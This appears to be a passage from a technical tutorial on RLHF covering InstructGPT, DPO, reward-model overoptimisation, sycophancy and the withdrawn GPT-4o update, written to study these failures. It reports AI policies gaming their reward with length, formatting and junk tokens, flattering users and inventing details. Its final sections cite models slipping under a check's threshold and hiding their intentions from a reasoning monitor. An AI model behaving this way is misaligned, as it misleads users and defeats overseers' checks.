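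About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the example responses and ranked the models' outputs. They had passed a test on recognising sensitive or harmful text. A second group, who had not taken the test and had contributed no training data, agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, slightly more often than the contractors did. The reward models also predicted new people's choices fairly well. When trained on rankings from four fifths of the contractors, they predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

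In the last stage of the pipeline, PPO ran with a KL penalty on every token. The final version added a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{web text}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The researchers added it because PPO alone had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They called this decline an "alignment tax".

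Mixing in web text reduced the drops in performance on all these tests without making contractors like the responses less. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below. Raising $\beta$ worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores, even with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, but abilities that those prompts don't exercise can still suffer.

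Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the comparison favoured InstructGPT because the test prompts came from people who were using instruction-following models. The result still held when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix with examples of good answers. Results were also similar for prompts originally written for GPT-3 and for judgements from the second group of contractors. At equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the prefix. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain, since imitation alone had already improved on GPT-3 with the prefix.

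Other gains were smaller or depended on the request. On tasks that should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of responses and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as many when given no such instruction, and far more when asked to be toxic. Tests of social bias showed no improvement. The model also accepted false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It hedged on simple questions too, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility.

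### What has changed since InstructGPT

Both projects are now history, though their objective survives. The table compares InstructGPT with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from the end of 2025.

| | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation before reinforcement learning | Responses written by contractors | Responses written by specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning in one domain |
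| Source of rewards | One reward model fitted to rankings | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt for the rest |
| Algorithm | PPO with a critic | GRPO |
| KL penalty | K1 in the reward | Corrected K3 in the loss, with a strength that varies by domain |
| Computing after pretraining | About 2% of pretraining | More than 10% of pretraining |

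DeepSeek trains on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single mixed stage, because a model that learns them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. InstructGPT used web text to address the same problem. In DeepSeek-V4, the 2026 successor, the policy itself serves as the reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

The closed form also leads to a way of training on comparisons that uses neither a separate reward model nor new samples. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov and colleagues, derives the method (DPO for short) from the equation that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

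$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the number nobody can compute drops out. What remains is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-ratios in place of rewards:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

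The average runs over a fixed set of comparisons, and ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient. The policy now doubles as a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the implicit reward $\hat{r}$ of a response. For one comparison, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\bigl(\hat{r}(x, y^-) - \hat{r}(x, y^+)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

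Each training update moves along the score vector of the preferred response and against that of the rejected one. The weight on the update is the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards, as in fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weight.

In the example, labellers chose A over B in three of four comparisons and C over A in two of three. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is three times as large for A as for B and twice as large for C as for A. The only probabilities that satisfy this are 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. Fitting rewards first and then finding the best policy gave the same answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that skipping the separate reward-fitting step does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent, because every reward function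 matches some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt.

### Where DPO and sampling differ

The practical case for DPO is strong. It keeps two models in memory instead of PPO's four, generates no text during training, and avoids both the noise of policy gradients and the mismatch between sampler and trainer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler code and more stable training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or exceeded it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

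Ahmadian and colleagues' 2024 comparison was less favourable to DPO. Their REINFORCE-style methods outperformed it on summaries and dialogue. Neither comparison is conclusive, because each team was testing its own preferred method and PPO is easy to set up badly, as the very short PPO responses in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests show.

The agreement between the two routes in the example also depends on A not having won all four comparisons with B. If it had, no finite difference in reward would fit best. DPO's implicit rewards are log-ratios of probabilities, so B's probability would shrink towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. With a separate reward model, developers usually stop fitting after one pass over the data, so the reward stays finite and the KL penalty keeps some of the policy's probability on B.

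A second difficulty is that the loss does not measure how likely the policy is to give responses outside the data. If labellers had compared only A and B, the policy $(0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$ would have the lowest possible loss, but so would $(0.05, 0.01, 0.94)$, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The loss would be the same if the third response were gibberish instead of a clear answer. A reward model can also be wrong about such a response, but in reinforcement learning the policy samples the response as soon as it becomes common. The reward model then scores it, the KL penalty applies to it, and people can label it in the next round.

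Fresh labels seem to help. Ziegler and colleagues found an advantage for them on Reddit posts and also on news articles, where labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons to the one trained without them 65% of the time. Both policies were trained with reinforcement learning, so the difference was in the data, though the researchers warn that training runs varied a good deal. DPO can also run in rounds, with new responses and comparisons each time, but then it loses the advantage of not having to sample.

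DPO shares the problems of the fitted reward because its loss makes the same assumptions about how people choose. In 2025, Gölz and colleagues proved lower bounds on how badly RLHF can serve a population whose preferences differ, and these bounds also apply to DPO.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO and DPO as two ways to optimize the same objective, and the choice depends mostly on where the feedback comes from. DPO suits a team with a fixed set of comparisons and little computing power. When a checker or judge model can evaluate any new response, methods that sample new responses can use those evaluations, so DeepSeek-V3.2 uses GRPO for all its tasks.

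## How training against a learned reward goes wrong

A reward model learns from responses that people have compared, and its rewards are most reliable for responses that resemble those. The policy gradient uses every reward in the same way, reliable or not. To see the consequence, write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat{R} = R + e$. The slope for the logit of response $k$ then splits into two parts:

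$$\frac{\partial \hat{J}}{\partial z_k} = \pi(k)\,\bigl(R(k) - J\bigr) + \pi(k)\,\bigl(e(k) - \bar{e}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average error over the policy's responses. The first part is the gradient we want. The second part raises the probability of every response whose error is more favourable than average, however bad the response is.

Training can fail in three ways. The reward model may be wrong about responses unlike any that people compared. It may correctly predict people's choices when those choices are biased. Or it may rank every response correctly but give them such similar rewards that the policy hardly learns. Showing a suspicious response to the labellers can distinguish the first two problems. If they reject it, the reward model is wrong, and if they choose it, the comparisons are biased.

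### Errors on unfamiliar responses

Suppose the wrong answer B starts with a probability of only 0.001, so no comparison includes it, while the probabilities of A and C keep their ratio of five to two. The reward model correctly assigns rewards of 1 to A and 2 to C, but it assigns 4 to B instead of 0. The closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the probability of each answer as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks.

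| $\beta$ | Divergence | Probability of B | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.001 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.037 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.125 | 2.03 | 1.53 |
| 0.25 | 6.07 | 0.909 | 3.81 | 0.18 |

At first both rewards rise, because probability moves from A to C while B is still too rare to matter. Later B gains most of the probability, and the true reward collapses while the learned reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

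Real reward models make similar mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high rewards to responses containing apologies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic reports that many of its early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The harmlessness comparisons recorded which response was more harmful, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a sensitive request looks like.

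### The curves of 2022

Measuring overoptimisation takes far more human judgements than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters on a smaller model's rewards, and took the gold model's score as the true reward.

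Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the later damage, and their values differ between methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't hold when $d$ is very small.

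The second formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,d$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the gold reward peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. With $a = 1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

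Random noise in the learned reward cannot explain why the true reward falls after its peak. If the noise is independent of the true reward, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra unit of learned reward brings half a unit of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses that have moved outside the reward model's training data, as B does in the table.

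"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant" had reported a related pattern a few months earlier: during most of training, the learned reward rose almost in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Small changes to a policy explain this, because the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the divergence in proportion to its square. For the best policy under a weak pull towards reward, the gain is approximately

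$$\Delta \hat{J} \approx \sigma \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial policy. With the rewards fitted to the seven comparisons and $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts a gain of 0.38, and the actual gain is 0.36.

Anthropic also split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained the policy on rewards from one model and used the other only to evaluate the policy's responses. The two models' rewards agreed early in training, but later the evaluating model gave lower rewards than the one used for training. Reward models can share mistakes, so this test probably understates the problem.

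### Tests on newer models

The coefficients of 2022 belong to GPT-3 models, but the pattern persists. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted Qwen3 reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory limits the gain in true reward to about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min(\mathrm{KL},\, \log M)}$$

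where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, further optimisation adds nothing, because the data contain too little information to identify better responses. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats.

In the experiments, the highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000, the full range. The exact law is uncertain because a formula with $\log M$ fitted some of the data equally well, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished responses and did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether training reaches the same limit.

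Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models supplied the gold reward. After 600 steps, 41 to 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. But the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and always ended within 0.1 standard deviations of its peak. With a KL penalty, the main harm from overoptimisation in these runs was wasted training.

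Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula with $\log d$ also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

### What the KL penalty can do

In the example, the penalty would work well if we could stop at $\beta = 0.7$, but choosing that value requires the last column of the table, which nobody can see in practice. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

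Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their runs to the penalty. When they lowered its weight to 0.001 in one exploratory run, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05.

The penalty can also fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this. Suppose the reference model produces a response with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and those high rewards are all errors. A policy that gives such responses with probability $10/t$ gains at least about 10 in expected reward. Its divergence from the reference model is 0.08 nats when $t$ is 1,000 and only 0.00015 nats when $t$ is a million. Some policies can therefore reach any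 expected reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference model.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit. They examined two open reward models and found that the rewards for text written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards and found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 0.03 to the expected reward at a divergence of 13 nats.

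This makes the catastrophic case unlikely for reward models of that kind, and capping the reward would rule it out. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues themselves think it fails in practice. It fails in the table above, where the only large error is on the worst response.

### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and audits

Once B makes up a few per cent of the responses, labellers can reject it in new comparisons, and the next reward model gives it a low reward.

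Anthropic tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One compared only responses from early models. The other drew equally on early models, responses chosen by best-of-$n$, and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Since the datasets were the same size, the gain came from the kinds of responses people compared.

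Each round of retraining the reward model helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the gold reward, so going from two rounds to four helps as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that every round follows the same curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, though the gains shrank. One reason may be that good responses are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between responses from early models, but only 67% of choices between responses from trained policies.

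An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by taking their lowest reward. If a second model had given B its correct reward of 0, the minimum would be 0 and the error would disappear. If both models make the same mistake, the ensemble repeats it. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but Wang and colleagues got a bad result when they used the lower of the rewards from a Qwen and a Llama reward model. Two Gemma 4 models preferred the responses of the policy trained with this ensemble to the untrained policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used one reward model and no remedy. Responses from the ensemble-trained policy also grew to 728 tokens. This result comes from a single pair of small reward models, so it doesn't show that ensembles usually make results worse.

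Occasional checks by a better judge were more effective in the same experiments. In one version, a random 20% of responses received the gold reward instead of the learned one, minus a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. The preference rate rose to 71.4%. Checking 2% of responses with penalties ten times as large kept the expected penalty the same but barely helped, partly because a few enormous penalties dominated the updates.

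### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploitable errors often form sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response changes the learned reward a lot. They steer training towards flatter regions by subtracting the squared length of the gradient from the objective:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the deduction. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference to estimate how the gradient's length changes. This more than doubles the time for a policy update. In the mathematics runs, an update still took only 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

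They compared the method with a KL penalty on general instructions, tuning the strength of each separately. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a Qwen 2.5 policy's response over a reference response.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
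| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the comparisons for the reward models, so these figures measure success with one judge, not with people. A test on school mathematics measured true accuracy instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged the answers of a policy of the same size. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs with a smaller policy and no regularisation, the responses filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

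The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and text fits neither assumption well. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that a reward model could be wrong across a broad, flat region, and the method might then lead the policy into it. B's error in the example is of this kind if the reward model overrates every wrong answer that sounds technical.

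### Length and formatting

Longer responses with headings and lists tend to receive higher rewards. This preference comes partly from people, who may take length as a sign of effort, and partly from the reward model. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, which stops being true for very long answers.

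Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that copying bias isn't the whole explanation. The shorter response won 55.6% of their comparisons, yet the responses of a Qwen policy trained on a Llama reward model grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Length accounted for an estimated 14 to 30% of the learned reward that the gold reward did not support, though this estimate rests on correlations and overlaps with formatting. They measured the effect of formatting more directly, by deleting headings and lists and recomputing the rewards. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported reward for a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with a Llama reward model.

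Adding a length penalty, the obvious remedy, gave worse results than training without one. It shortened responses to 152 tokens, but the Gemma judges preferred them to the untrained policy's only 60.4% of the time. For DPO-like methods, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" found that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A policy that can't gain reward through length can still exploit other features that the reward model scores highly.

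Developers usually discover such side effects only after a full training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict them from a sample of the current policy's responses. Let $f$ be any measurable feature, such as the number of headings, and $\Delta r$ the change in each response's reward after an edit to the reward model. Early in training, the edit changes the average of $f$ by an amount proportional to

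$$\operatorname{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$$

with the covariance taken over responses to the same prompt. This is the policy gradient in its covariance form. If $f$ is 1 for response $k$ and 0 otherwise, its covariance with the reward is the slope for that response's logit.

In 54 training runs, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent, and it explained 82% of their size. Forecasts of which edits would most reduce the unsupported reward were nearly perfect for the first 30 steps. By step 200, the order had reversed for edits designed as experiments, but not for real upgrades of the reward model.

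### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A reward model can encourage it even when it predicts labellers' preferences perfectly. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an earlier analysis of human comparisons found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. The usual quality checks don't catch this kind of bias, because labellers who share it agree with each other.

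*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user believes the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and the policy agrees in 30% of its responses before training. If the reward is 0.5 higher for agreeing than for correcting, the best policy agrees 41% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 76% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. If the initial rate were 1%, the same bias would raise it to 1.6% and 7%, respectively. The bias therefore has much less effect on a model that almost always gives the correct answer before training.

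When optimisation is weak, agreement increases if and only if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can determine the result, so comparing averages is not enough. The paper proposes subtracting just enough reward from responses that agree with a false belief to keep agreement from increasing. In the example, this penalty is 0.5. Applying it requires recognising that a belief is false and that the response endorses it, which is easier for the colour of the sky than for politics or personal advice.

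The condition fits what Wang and colleagues observed. Their reward models gave about the same reward whether or not a response followed the user's wrong suggestion, although the gold reward was much lower for responses that followed it. Training neither increased nor reduced sycophancy. The comparisons came from gold reward models instead of people, so they contained little human preference for agreement that the reward models could learn.

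### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's system prompt in response on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that combined several changes, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

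The tests before release had the same weakness. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy, and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the test results were good.

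The case is strong evidence that developers can miss a serious change when their tests measure the same thing as their reward. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs reward alone, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time.

Fixing a failure like this requires changing what people judge or adding a different source of reward, because more comparisons or a larger reward model would only give more precise predictions of the same approval. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

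### Accurate rewards that teach too little

A reward model can also fail without a single ranking error. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that learning depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. In the three-response example the reason takes one line. The slope for each logit is $\pi(k)(R(k) - J)$, so the sizes of all the slopes add up to

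$$\sum_k \pi(k)\,\lvert R(k) - J \rvert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

With rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the slopes add up to 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.7. If the rewards barely differ, the gradient must be small.

The original policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes it under each of two reward models.

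| Reward model | Rewards for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | True expected reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 1.01, 1.00, 1.02 | 3 of 3 | 0.00005 | 0.90 |
| Less accurate | 0, 1, 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.29 | 0.99 |

The true expected reward starts at 0.90. Training against the first model barely changes the policy. The second model wrongly scores B above A, but it scores C much higher, and the policy improves.

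Multiplying the flat rewards by 100 would restore the gradient on this prompt, but in real training the same factor would apply to every prompt, including those whose rewards already differ widely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also restore the gradient here, but it has the drawback for noisy rewards described earlier.

For real language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound becomes ten times as long. For policies with a separate logit for each response, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one.

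They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using a strong reward model as the gold standard and putting all rewards on a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair as the gold model did, but they had compressed the differences between its rewards, which left a variance of 0.11. Training against it raised the gold reward considerably more slowly than training against less accurate models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. During the first couple of passes over the data, training against one of the learned rewards even worked better than training directly on the gold reward, whose variance was 0.26.

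After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and −0.40 with its accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial model with perfect accuracy and low variance, so it doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because an inaccurate reward model stops improving the gold reward sooner and may then lower it.

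One remedy is to fit the reward model to comparisons of the policy's own responses. This raised the variance from 0.31, when all the comparisons came from other models, to 0.63, when all of them came from the policy. Accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0%. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. In tests with several Pythia and Llama policies, the most effective of four public reward models differed between policies.

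A small gradient at the start of training means that the policy has hardly begun to learn, but late in training it can mean that the policy has settled on a broad plateau of high reward. Gradient regularisation can therefore favour small gradients without contradicting the points above.

### Whether exploiting the reward spreads

A policy that learns to exploit its reward model on one kind of prompt may behave differently on others. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that were rare in training. They asked about 300 invented studies, laws, novels, towns and companies, where the honest answer is that the model can't verify them. They also asked ordinary factual questions.

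| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty, and both policies became more likely to make things up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Policies trained on it made things up much less, but they also stopped answering questions that have answers. The training prompts contained few questions of this kind, so the habits must have carried over from other requests.

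Policies may also adapt to attempts to catch them. When a check applied only to responses on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount, slightly more responses than expected fell just below that limit. The excess was 3.7%, and the difference from the result under random checks could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against a monitor that read a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

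All of these habits earned reward or avoided a penalty during training. A more worrying possibility is that learning to exploit a reward also makes a model deceptive or harmful in unrelated tasks, where such behavior earns nothing. The probes for invention and sycophancy did not test this, but the policies that learned to invent details became no more sycophantic, which gives some reason for caution about assuming it.
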